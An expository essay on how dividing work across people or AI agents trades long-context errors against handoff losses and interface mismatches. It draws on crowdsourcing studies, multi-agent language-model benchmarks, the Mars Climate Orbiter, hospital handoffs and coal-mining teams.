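In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how important each scene was in a 104-minute film and in a detective story of about 4,200 words. In the story, two police officers touch the same man in a burning flat. One later insists that he was still warm and the other that he was already cold, and their superiors suspect that they left him to die. The officers disagree because one had just been handling snow and the other had been touching a hot wall. A worker who sees only the passage with the snow cannot know that the solution depends on it.

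To build a context tree, workers each summarise a few neighbouring scenes. Others vote on the best summaries and combine them, level by level, until one summary covers the whole story. A second group then reads down the tree, from the overall summary to the more detailed ones, and rates the importance of what each part contains, so no one has to read the whole story.

Verroios and Bernstein compared the results with rankings by four experienced reviewers who had seen everything. When the task was to choose up to eight of the film's most important scenes, the tree identified three to four times as many of the reviewers' choices as workers who saw only four scenes did. For the story the improvement was about 50 per cent. In both cases the tree did nearly as well as Mechanical Turk workers who had watched the whole film or read the whole story.

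Some workers received only the top-level summary before they rated individual scenes. For the story, this worked about as well as the full tree, because the summary mentioned nearly all the important events. The film's summary left out important parts of the plot, and ratings based on it were clearly worse.

The context tree cost $210 for the film and $70 for the story, about three times as much as asking workers to rate isolated scenes. It also cost more than paying people to watch the whole film ($80) or read the whole story ($40). For material of this length, keeping the work undivided was the best way to provide context. A context tree makes sense for material such as a ten-season television series, which would take one person too long to watch.

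More context does not always help, even when it is free. Li, Manns and colleagues (*Dropping the Baton?*, 2019) gave crowd workers a mystery adapted from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. Fifteen reports, ten of them relevant, contained clues that the New York Stock Exchange was the target of a fictional terrorist attack. Different workers handled each of five stages, from picking out relevant reports to writing up a conclusion. Li and colleagues varied how many items each worker saw at once. The table shows the results of the first two stages.

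| Reports per worker | Relevant reports kept (of 10) | Irrelevant reports kept (of 5) | Relevant reports ignored when extracting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Three | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Workers who saw one report at a time discarded two that named the terrorists only by alias, because the aliases were listed in a different report. Those who saw all fifteen kept every relevant report but made false connections. One thought a Dutch passport mattered because a suspicious phone call had come from the Netherlands, but the passport belonged to a different crime. In the second stage, where workers extracted the important facts, those with the most to read overlooked whole documents.

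Li and colleagues ran each version of this comparison once, and only three people judged the reports in the version that showed all fifteen, so the exact counts are weak evidence. None of the three versions found the target. Still, the results suggest that the right amount of context depends on the task. People need other material for comparison when they judge whether something is relevant, but they extract facts from a dense report better when they have less to read.

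In writing tasks, much of the context exists only in the requester's head. The *WearWrite* team (2015), whose system let authors direct a crowd of writers from a smartwatch, found that some passages an author would have considered easy were unexpectedly hard for workers who did not know the field. *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks* (Salehi, Teevan and colleagues, 2017) compared several ways for a requester to explain what a text needed, weighing their value to the worker against the effort they took. For early drafts, stating the biggest problem with the text was useful and took little effort. For later drafts, highlighting the passages that needed improvement helped more. Salehi and colleagues also point out that explaining a complex task to a stranger can be more work than it is worth, which is one reason most crowd work stays simple.

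### The cost of a long context

The opposite approach is to give one worker the whole job, so that nobody has to write or read a summary. For a language model, this means everything it has read and written stays in its context, and models make more mistakes as their context fills up. In a test by Modarressi and colleagues, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of text as with a short passage. OpenAI's GPT-4o was one of the better models, and its score fell from 99.3 to 69.7. Newer models handle long texts better, but few people would claim the effect is gone.

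Tran and Kiela looked for the point where the benefit of splitting a question into steps outweighs the loss from passing messages. They replaced a share of the tokens in each question's context with random ones. With 30 per cent replaced, the single agent still beat the sequential team. At 50 per cent the two were closer, and at 70 per cent the team was clearly better. Neither deleting tokens nor adding irrelevant sentences had the same effect. Splitting therefore seemed to help when misleading material could derail a single agent's reasoning, but not simply because there was more to read.

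Random words are a crude substitute for the notes and results that an agent accumulates during a long job. Anchan and Sen (2026) model this accumulation in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their model, a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. A single agent becomes less reliable with each step because its context keeps growing, an effect they call the attention tax. A divided system gives each agent a few steps and a fresh context, but it incurs a handoff tax whenever one agent writes a note for the next.

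They illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a note to a new agent is 300 tokens long. The chance that a step succeeds is e^(−g), where g depends on the number of tokens in context, c:

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

Chances of success multiply across steps, so the values of g add up. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers as plausible values and did not measure them. The calculations below apply their formulas to a ledger of 20 transactions.

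Between the first transaction and the last, a single agent's context grows from 1,400 to 9,000 tokens, and its risk of error on each step, g, rises from 0.9 to 4.6 per cent. The 20 values of g sum to 0.56, so the agent gets the whole ledger right with probability e^(−0.56), or about 57 per cent.

Now divide the ledger among four agents with five transactions each. The first starts from the instructions alone, and its values of g sum to 0.065. The other three also have a note to read, which brings each of their sums to 0.0725. There are three handoffs, and each adds a cost h:

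0.065 + 3 × (0.0725 + h) = 0.2825 + 3h

If h is 0.02, each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2 per cent, the total is 0.3425, and the four agents succeed about 71 per cent of the time. If h is 0.15, each handoff lowers the chance by about 14 per cent, and the four agents succeed only about 48 per cent of the time, less often than the single agent. The two systems are equally likely to succeed when 0.2825 + 3h equals 0.56, which makes h about 0.09.

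The size of the pieces matters as well. The table uses the same illustrative numbers to compare five ways of dividing the 20 transactions.

| Division | Success if h = 0.02 | Success if h = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 20 transactions | 57% | 57% |
| Two agents, 10 each | 67% | 59% |
| Four agents, 5 each | 71% | 48% |
| Ten agents, 2 each | 67% | 21% |
| Twenty agents, 1 each | 56% | 5% |

Even with cheap handoffs, giving every transaction to a new agent is slightly worse than not dividing the ledger at all. With expensive handoffs, one division in the middle is still just worthwhile, but any more do harm. This is Becker and Murphy's rule again, with a growing context as the reason to divide and lost information as the cost of coordination. For long tasks, Anchan and Sen derive a formula for the best number of steps per agent:

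m* = √(2h / a)

Here a is the increase in g with each extra step, which is 0.002 for the ledger. The formula gives about 4.5 steps when h is 0.02 and about 12 when h is 0.15.

The model also explains why researchers had reached such different conclusions about teams of agents. If g did not grow with the context, a long memory would not hurt the single agent, every handoff would be a pure loss, and Tran and Kiela's conclusion would hold for tasks of any length. But if g keeps growing with the context, a divided system does better once tasks are long enough, however large the loss at each handoff.

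### What the ledger experiment measured

Anchan and Sen then ran the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. To make the task harder than plain addition, they included transactions that released money held back earlier or reversed an earlier payment. These identified the earlier entry only by a reference number, so the agent had to remember the amount. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note.

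The single agent's reliability fell much faster than in the illustration. It got 2.7 per cent of transactions wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context, about 18 per cent at around 15,000, and 71 per cent above 36,000. Irrelevant text did much less harm. In a separate pilot, the same model did short arithmetic problems about as accurately after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose as with none. But it more often failed to follow an instruction given at the start of the text. With the longest texts, about a quarter of its replies lacked the required line stating the answer, although the number was nearly always right.

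To measure the loss from a handoff, Anchan and Sen had an agent process twelve transactions, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a new agent that had only the handoff note. The new agents had a lower error rate, 2.0 per cent against 5.2 per cent, because their contexts were much shorter. After correcting for context length, Anchan and Sen estimated the loss from a handoff at 0.036. From this and the measured error rates, they calculated that dividing the work should be worthwhile for ledgers of ten or more transactions.

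They compared the two systems on 100 ledgers of each length. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right.

| Transactions | Single agent | Agents with 5 transactions each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The divided system did better at every length. On a slightly different measure of success, which counted the individual steps and ignored percentage fees, the model's predictions for both systems were within nine percentage points of the actual results. This is good evidence that a long context can hurt performance more than a handoff, but weaker evidence that the model can predict exactly when. All three lengths are well past the predicted crossover of ten, and Anchan and Sen settled some details of the analysis after finishing the runs. The estimated loss from a handoff is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10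 to 0.18. Both systems had the same token limit per step, but on the shortest ledgers the divided system wrote twice as many tokens in total because of its notes.

The experiment also made handoffs easy. Anchan and Sen told each agent to write down the balance, every amount still on hold, and the last twelve transactions. No reversal or release referred back more than twelve steps, so this list covered everything a later agent could need, much like the boxes on a Shinsei clerk's screen. An agent that had to work out for itself what its successor would need, as the tunnel engineer must and the relay players had to, might have written a worse note.

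Even a complete note passes on earlier mistakes. Some transactions charged a fee as a percentage of the current balance. In the divided system, agents got 7 per cent of these wrong among the first ten transactions and 72 per cent wrong after the fiftieth. The error rate rose because many of the later agents had inherited a wrong balance and could not have noticed it from the note, just as nobody in the 41-player relay noticed the faulty line.

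### Better notes and a way back to the original

If context is lost at the handoff, longer messages should help, up to a point. In Anchan and Sen's experiment, the estimated loss fell from 0.077 to 0.015 as notes grew from about 140 to 255 tokens, although these estimates are as uncertain as the main one. *TeamGym* (2026) reports a clearer effect from tests in which AI agents each held different information about a legal problem and had to reach a joint decision. Raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the teams' success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, but raising it to 256 brought no further improvement. Messages too short to hold the relevant facts do a lot of damage, though adding a fairly small number of words may be enough to prevent it.

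Another solution is to let the next agent check the original. In *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning*, Mitra and Ulukus (2026) describe a system in which one copy of a model works on a long document before handing over to a fresh copy. The new copy starts with a short summary, a list of open questions, and working files such as a table of events found so far, rather than the old conversation. It can also consult the full document and, if the summary looks doubtful, the complete record of what earlier copies did. It can therefore recover anything a summary omits, so the data processing inequality poses no problem here.

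With GPT-5-mini, this design beat a single run on all four long-document tests that Mitra and Ulukus tried. The smallest improvement was from 87 to 92 per cent, on a test where many answers could be looked up directly, and the largest was from 14 to 38 per cent. But the chained system cost about two and a half times as much per task, and they did not compare it with a single agent given the same amount of computation. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation and not from the fresh starts. Tran and Kiela raise this objection against many reported successes of teams.

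Access to the original helps only workers who have time to read it. The copies of GPT-5-mini together processed almost 100,000 tokens per task, about as much text as a novel. The relay players also had access to everything their predecessors had written, but they had only ten minutes.

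## Errors where the pieces meet

Even workers with plenty of time and complete notes can produce pieces that do not fit. Suppose one engineer designs a tram tunnel with 4 metres of clearance, and another picks a tram that needs 4.2. Someone who checks only the tunnel or only the tram will find nothing wrong, and it may be nobody's job to check whether they fit together. How many such mistakes are possible depends on where the planners divide the job.

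### Counting the links across a cut

Suppose a city splits the design of a tram line between two teams. The job has four parts: the route, the tunnels, the vehicles, and the maintenance depot. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many decisions have to fit both parts in each pair. Six decisions, such as where each tunnel begins and how steeply it climbs, have to fit both the route and the tunnels.

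| | Route | Tunnels | Vehicles | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | – | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Tunnels | 6 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 1 | – | 5 |
| Depot | 1 | 0 | 5 | – |

If one team takes the route and tunnels and the other takes the vehicles and depot, only 3 of the 14 shared decisions involve both teams: the tightest curve, the height of the tunnels, and where the depot joins the line. If one team takes the route and vehicles and the other takes the tunnels and depot, 13 of the 14 involve both teams.

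Each team has two parts either way. Suppose people within a team always agree, but two teams reach different answers to a shared decision 5 per cent of the time. With 3 shared decisions, the probability that everything fits is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. With 13 shared decisions and equally good engineers, it falls to 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if it can be divided well, with links between its parts that are weak, though not negligible, compared with the links inside each part. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided by thin partitions into cubicles, each starting at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles in any one room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. In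 a table of heat flow rates between pairs of cubicles, the large numbers form a block for each room, and the rest are small or zero.

Over a short period, each room therefore behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over a long period, the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen. The same two properties make a divided job manageable. Teams can work alone for a while, and when they need to talk, a summary is enough. For example, the people who choose the vehicles need to know the height of the tunnel but not what kind of rock it goes through.

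Simon also told a parable to show why such pieces are useful. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part, Tempus finishes about 44 watches in every million attempts. Simon estimated that a watch takes Tempus 4,000 times as long as it takes Hora. He undercounted the time Hora spends on subassemblies that succeed, and the correct ratio is nearer 2,000, but Hora is still far faster.

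Hora's method works only because ten parts hold together without the other 990. In the tram project with 13 shared decisions, neither half holds together on its own, because any revision by one team can undo what the other has finished.

Simon thought that most complex systems in nature are nearly decomposable, but he also raised the possibility that people fail to notice or understand the ones that aren't. Similarly, the jobs that firms have divided successfully are probably the ones that were easiest to divide, so their success is a poor guide to how well other jobs can be divided.

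He also noticed that an outline has room for relations among its main headings and within each heading, but a link between details under different headings "has no place in the outline" and tends to get lost. A planner who works down from "vehicles" to the tram's height and from "tunnels" to their clearance may never compare the two.

### Choosing pieces by what they hide

The designer of a system can often reduce the links in a table like this one by dividing the system differently. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed this with a small program that makes an index. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end until it has every rotation of the line, then prints the rotations of all the lines in alphabetical order. "Tram line costs", for example, appears under C, L and T.

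Most programmers would give each step its own module, a piece of the program that one person or group is responsible for. One module reads the text, the next makes the rotations, another sorts them, and another prints the result. Every module then depends on exactly how the text is stored in memory.

Parnas instead proposed building each module around a decision and hiding that decision from the other modules. One module stores the lines, and no other module relies on how it does so. To get the third letter of a word, for example, other modules call a function. Parnas then went through five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

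| Decision that changes | Modules affected, split by steps | Modules affected, split by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | 1 |
| Storing an index of rotations instead of the rotations | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting everything at once instead of as needed | 2 | 1 |

The two ways of dividing responsibility could produce identical programs, instruction for instruction. The split by hidden decisions also lets people start working separately sooner, because the groups only have to agree on the names of some functions and what each one takes and returns. In the split by steps, they have to design the shared tables together, which is a large part of the work.

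Parnas reasoned through these cases without running an experiment, and a good programmer could write the whole index in a week or two. The example therefore shows how the mechanism works but not how much it matters in a large project. Hiding decisions is also hard to do well. Parnas's own version specified the order of the rotations, which no other module needed to know, and he called this a design error.

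He concluded that it is "almost always incorrect" to start dividing a program from a flowchart of its steps. Many workflows on microtask platforms follow a flowchart, and so does a team of AI agents in which each takes one step and passes on the result. Dividing work this way does no harm while the format of the results stays fixed, as at Shinsei Bank, but when the format has to change, every later step has to change too.

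### Firms that missed a change in the connections

A sensible division of work can also go out of date. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together, which they call architectural knowledge. A firm that makes large ceiling fans knows about motors, blades and controls. A portable fan has the same components, but the motor sits in the room beside the blade, and the housing is smaller, so the housing's weight affects how well the blade works. The firm's expertise in each component is still useful, but some of what it learned about combining them is now wrong.

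Henderson and Clark argue that firms are bad at noticing this because of how they organise themselves. In a young industry, engineers try many arrangements. Early cars had petrol, electric or steam engines, and some had a tiller instead of a steering wheel. Once one arrangement wins, firms stop studying the alternatives and compete to improve the components. Their routines and communication channels come to match the existing product, and they gradually forget what they knew about the alternatives.

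Xerox, which invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers, took almost eight years to bring out a competitive small copier after rivals did so in the mid-1970s, and lost half its market share in that time. The electronics firm RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio in the 1950s but saw little reason to pursue it. Sony then entered the American market with such a radio, which it built with technology licensed from RCA.

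Xerox and RCA are well-known failures and may not be representative. Henderson and Clark's main evidence is a study of a whole industry, the makers of photolithographic aligners, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Leadership passed to a different firm with each new generation of the machine. One early leader, Kasper Instruments, sold aligners in which the mask carrying the pattern touched the wafer. When Canon brought out a machine that kept a small gap between them, Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own. They missed how much now depended on how the gap-setting mechanism worked with the rest of the machine. This is only one industry, and established firms can fall behind for other reasons, but a lack of skill with the components doesn't easily explain Kasper's misjudgement.

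### Organisation and failures in Windows Vista

The programmer Melvin Conway proposed in 1968 that organisations produce designs which are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". If the connections between teams do shape the connections between components, an organisation chart should help to predict where a product will fail. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested this prediction forty years later in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, using Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand engineers.

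The software consisted of thousands of binaries, files of compiled code that each do part of the work. Nagappan and his colleagues calculated eight measures of the organisation behind each binary, including the number of engineers who had edited it, the number who had since left the company, and the share of edits made by the part of the company that owned it. Another measure was the level in the organisation chart of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits. A manager low in the chart probably knows the code, but if the edits came from all over the company, there may be nobody able to judge a risky repair. The number of engineers matters because 32 people working on one binary form 496 pairs, and any pair can misunderstand each other.

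A statistical model based on the eight organisational measures predicted which binaries were prone to fail after release better than models based on the code. Of the binaries it flagged, 86 per cent were failure-prone, and it found 84 per cent of all the failure-prone ones. The corresponding figures were 79 and 80 per cent for a model based on how much the code had changed, and 79 and 66 per cent for one based on the code's complexity.

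The study shows that its measures predict failures, but not that they cause them. A difficult or badly written component may attract more engineers and more edits because it keeps failing. One of the eight measures is the number of edits, which is close to a measure of how much the code changed. Still, the result is what one would expect if many bugs arose because engineers did not know what the others were doing.

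Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, compared binaries from the same product whose developers worked in one place with those whose developers worked at different sites. They found a negligible difference in failures after release, and it shrank further when they allowed for the number of developers.

The two results are compatible, because people on different continents can share a manager, tools and a clear idea of who owns what, and working in the same building doesn't guarantee any of these. At Microsoft, at least, physical distance seems to have mattered much less than how many people and departments worked on the same piece.

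### The Mars Climate Orbiter

An error in a single number passed from one team to another can destroy a project. Lockheed Martin built the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA launched in December 1998, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory steered it.

The orbiter had a solar panel on only one side, so sunlight pushed it unevenly and tended to turn it. Spinning wheels absorbed the turning force, and small thrusters fired every so often to let the wheels slow down. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path. A Lockheed Martin program on the ground calculated the strength of each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to work out where the orbiter was.

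The specification required the file to use newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators' software underestimated every nudge by that factor. The values were correct in pound-force seconds, and the numbers alone did not show which unit they were in.

There were several chances to catch the error. For the first four months, formatting faults made the file unusable, so the navigators relied on emails from the contractor about the firings. Soon after they got a working file in April 1999, they saw that something was wrong. But they could measure the orbiter's speed accurately only along the line towards Earth, and most of each nudge was at right angles to that line. NASA's investigation board found that the navigators raised their concerns informally instead of using the official procedure for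 reporting problems. The navigators also knew little about this spacecraft, whose thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as they had expected.

On 15 September 1999 the team made a course correction meant to bring the orbiter within 226 kilometres of the surface of Mars. Over the next week, new estimates put the closest approach at 150 to 170 kilometres, and estimates in the last day put it at about 110. The orbiter could survive an approach as close as roughly 80 kilometres. The team discussed a further correction but did not make one. On 23 September the spacecraft passed behind the planet and never made contact again. Later calculations put its closest approach at 57 kilometres.

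The division of work met Simon's standard. The navigators did not need to know how the thrusters worked, only how hard each firing had pushed the spacecraft, and a one-line conversion would have fixed the file. The board also criticised the testing of the ground software, the communication between the teams, and the staffing and training of the navigators. A narrow interface reduces the number of things that can go wrong, but someone still has to test it by following a value across it.

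### A better handoff in hospitals

Investigators are drawn to disasters, so their findings reveal little about how often interfaces fail or how much improving them helps. Hospitals offer better evidence because their staff hand over patients every day and record harm. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) studied the I-PASS handoff procedure in the children's departments of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada.

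The first four letters of the name stand for what the doctor going off duty covers for each patient: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The final S stands for synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions so that either doctor can notice a misunderstanding. The programme also included training, practice with feedback, and a standard written document.

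The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from six-month periods before and after each hospital adopted the programme. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23 per cent. Preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, or 30 per cent. The spoken handoff still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so other improvements during the same months could explain some of the change. But the rate of harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions, and a general change in the patients or the record-keeping would probably have affected that too. The reviewers who classified the errors did not know which period a case came from. Six of the nine hospitals improved significantly when analysed individually. The hospitals introduced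 the parts of the programme together, so the study can't separate the effect of repeating the information back from the effects of the training or the document.

### Teams of AI agents on divisible and sequential tasks

AI agents let researchers hold the workers constant and change only the task and the organisation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a matched budget for reasoning. In an independent team, the agents worked without talking, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a coordinated team, one agent assigned the work and checked what came back. In a peer team, the agents discussed the problem. The table gives a single agent's success rate on five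 kinds of task, and the percentage by which each team's rate was higher or lower.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Coordinated | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

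In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's filings while a second read the news and a third looked at the company's operations. None of them needed the others' results until the end. In the Minecraft tasks, each action changed what the agent could do next. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The game already showed all three the inventory, so the third agent had to use part of the team's budget to process messages from the other two.

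Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps depending on one another in sequence. This is plausible, but they reached the explanation after seeing the results. Their score for task complexity, which was meant to capture sequential dependence among other things, is almost the same for the financial tasks (0.41) and Minecraft (0.42). An independent count of the links between steps in each task, made in advance, would be a stronger test. Because the total budget was matched, each agent in a team got only part of it, so some of the 70 per cent loss may come from agents that had too little budget for their reasoning.

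Another widely quoted result, from Kim and colleagues, is that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in coordinated ones. They estimated these factors from the tokens in the agents' transcripts to measure the extra work caused by failures between agents, so the first figure does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Averaged over all tasks, independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of the time and single agents 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Coordinated teams failed 53.7 per cent of the time, so the coordinator roughly made up for the harm done by dividing the work. It was especially good at catching omissions. Agents overlooked a fact established earlier in 8.3 per cent of cases in coordinated teams, 11.2 per cent in peer teams and 24.1 per cent in independent ones.

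Meeting several requirements at once is hard even for an agent that does all the work itself. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) review 27 papers on the failures of AI agents. In one test they cover, agents planned trips of several days. GPT-4 often satisfied any one requirement, such as the budget or the choice of hotel, but only 0.6 per cent of its plans satisfied all of them. Later systems that combined stronger models with constraint-checking software reached about 65 per cent. GPT-4 worked without any handoffs. Its failures came from the number of links between the parts of the plan, which a team would also have had to deal with.

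### Two agents with half the data each

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how the structure of a task affects teams of agents by varying only how much information the agents must exchange. Each agent in a team received an equal share of the data, and the agents decided what to send to whom. In some tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent needs to send only one result. In others, such as computing running totals, an agent depends mainly on its neighbours. Sorting a list can require any agent to hear from any other. The study compared the teams with a single agent that held all the data. The table shows how often a single agent and a team of two succeeded, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

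| What has to cross | Single agent | Two agents | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result per agent | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15.2% |
| Results from neighbours | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| Possibly everything | 80.0% | 41.0% | 48.8% |

With ten agents the losses were 33, 70 and 85 per cent. The exact figures are doubtful, because Liu and colleagues elsewhere give this model an average success rate of 34.4 per cent with two agents, but the table implies about 62 per cent. Still, all three models they tested did best when little had to pass between agents and worst when everything might have to.

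The agents usually worked out whom to talk to, but failed at later steps. In a search for the largest number, nearly all of them reported to one agent, which is the efficient arrangement. In 37 per cent of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent answered 208 after contacting 28 of 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114. In 30 per cent of runs the agents settled on different answers, and in 29 per cent an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly. A run could fail in more than one way.

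Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested eleven models on 32 kinds of puzzle, each simple enough for one agent to solve with all the information. Two copies of the same model each saw half of a map, a network or a set of clues, and exchanged messages until one declared an answer. The weakest models' success rates were about half as high in pairs as alone, and stronger models lost less. All eleven lost most on maps and least on constraint puzzles, such as seating plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better on the constraint puzzles in pairs than alone.

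One failure resembles the Mars Climate Orbiter's on a small scale. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find a route across a street map, but only one could see the walls. It swapped rows and columns, so it reported walls at (1,3) and (4,2) when they were at (3,1) and (2,4). The other copy corrected some coordinates but accepted the list of walls, and the pair agreed on a route based on walls in the wrong places.

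Sun and colleagues identified four kinds of fault in the failed conversations. An agent stated something that neither half of the puzzle supported, did not ask its partner for a missing fact, never combined the two halves before answering, or accepted its partner's answer without working it out again. Two-thirds of the failed conversations contained at least two of these faults.

The researchers then added four instructions to the agents' prompts, one against each fault. Together, these recovered about 38 per cent of the loss, with a 95 per cent interval from 24 to 52. Without the instruction to work through the partner's answer again, the recovery fell to about 10 per cent. Leaving out the instruction to combine the halves made almost no difference. The instruction to work through the answer again resembles the last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver has to do something with the information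 before accepting it.

### How much of the loss comes from the task

If every message were complete, correct and understood, no loss would remain in the case of the Mars Climate Orbiter or the two-agent puzzles. In the puzzles, each agent could copy out its half for its partner, which would then have the whole puzzle, and a single agent can usually solve the whole puzzle. The loss that Sun and colleagues measured therefore comes from poor interfaces, including the 62 per cent that their instructions failed to recover. Most of the two-agent loss in the experiments by Liu and colleagues also comes from poor interfaces, since one agent with all the data did far better.

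The task still has a large effect, because it determines how much information must pass between the pieces. With the same models and ways of communicating, the loss in the table rises from 15 per cent when the agents look for the largest number to 49 per cent when they sort a list. A task with many links between its pieces offers more chances to make a mistake and needs longer messages. Better procedures can make a mistake at each link less likely, as they seem to have done in the nine hospitals, but reducing the number of links requires dividing the work differently. Parnas's index shows that a better division may exist even when the obvious one looks natural.

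Some tasks cannot be divided well. If every cell of the tram table held a 6, any division into two equal teams would leave 24 of the 36 shared decisions between the teams. Perfect messages would still prevent every mismatch, but each team would have to read nearly everything the other wrote. The loss would then be in time and reading instead of errors, with all the handoff overhead and long contexts of the ledger experiment. The Minecraft tasks are probably of this kind. The best team structure on them, a coordinator combined with discussion among the agents, still did 39 per cent worse than a single agent. It also took the most turns of any team structure, averaging 44 across all the tasks, compared with 7 for a single agent.

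## Planning separated from doing

In the Minecraft tasks, each action changed what the next one should be. Most long jobs have a milder form of this problem. When the ground is wetter than the survey indicated, or a supplier sends the wrong bolts, somebody has to change the plan. In Taylor's system, workers at the machines ran into these surprises, but only the planning department could change the plan.

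Suppose an instruction card tells a machinist to take a deep cut at high speed on a steel tyre, and the steel has a hard spot that will ruin the tool. The machinist can hear the tool begin to chatter, but the card sets the depth and speed, and the day's pay depends on finishing in the time it gives. Taylor wrote in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that managers should encourage workers' suggestions, test them, adopt any method that proved markedly better, and pay its inventor a premium. This could improve the card for later tyres, but it didn't help the machinist with the tyre already on the lathe.

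Separating planning from doing does more harm when surprises are frequent. Miners meet them on most shifts, while a clerk copying figures at Shinsei Bank might go all day without one.

### One coal face, fourteen groups

Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described the mechanisation of British coal mining in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951). Under the older method, a small group led itself, worked its own short stretch of coal, and knew the whole job. If the roof was bad, the group could slow down and set more props without asking anyone. Conveyors and cutting machines made a much longer face possible. Mines then spread 40 to 50 men along it over three shifts and gave each man one task. None of them saw the whole operation, and each shift had to deal with problems left by the last. Trist and Bamforth traced much of the low output and bad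 feeling to this way of organising the work. Bamforth had been a miner, and the paper relies more on experience and conversation than on measurement.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, a study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues first published in 1963, provides measurements comparing two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both used the same cutting machines and the same three-shift cycle. Miners undercut the coal and blasted it loose, shovelled it onto a conveyor while propping the roof, then moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels.

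On the "conventional" face, 38 men belonged to 14 groups, each responsible for one task and paid for that task. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single team and shared their pay equally. Each man had several skills, and the men decided among themselves who did what.

| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks each man worked at, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time spent on extra work, such as clearing up after other groups | 32% | Under 1% |
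| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles ahead of schedule after the filling shift | 0% | 22% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of what the face could yield | 78% | 95% |

On the conventional face, a group that finished early had to stop, because the next task belonged to somebody else. When the fillers, who shovelled the coal, fell behind, they could not call on the next shift to help. Management had to pay the next shift to finish the shovelling, and then send other men to help that shift with its own work. The lowest official responsible for the whole cycle was three ranks above the miners. On the composite face, each shift began with whatever came next. Under severe pressure, the men finished the most important tasks and left the rest for later. The composite face ran for 65 weeks before it missed a cut, and the conventional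 face ran for 12.

The composite team also took up less of its supervisors' time. Supervisors on the conventional face spent much of their time bargaining over a price list with 170 items, while the composite face's list had seven. With less to sort out, the composite face's managers found they could do without one of their three shift overseers.

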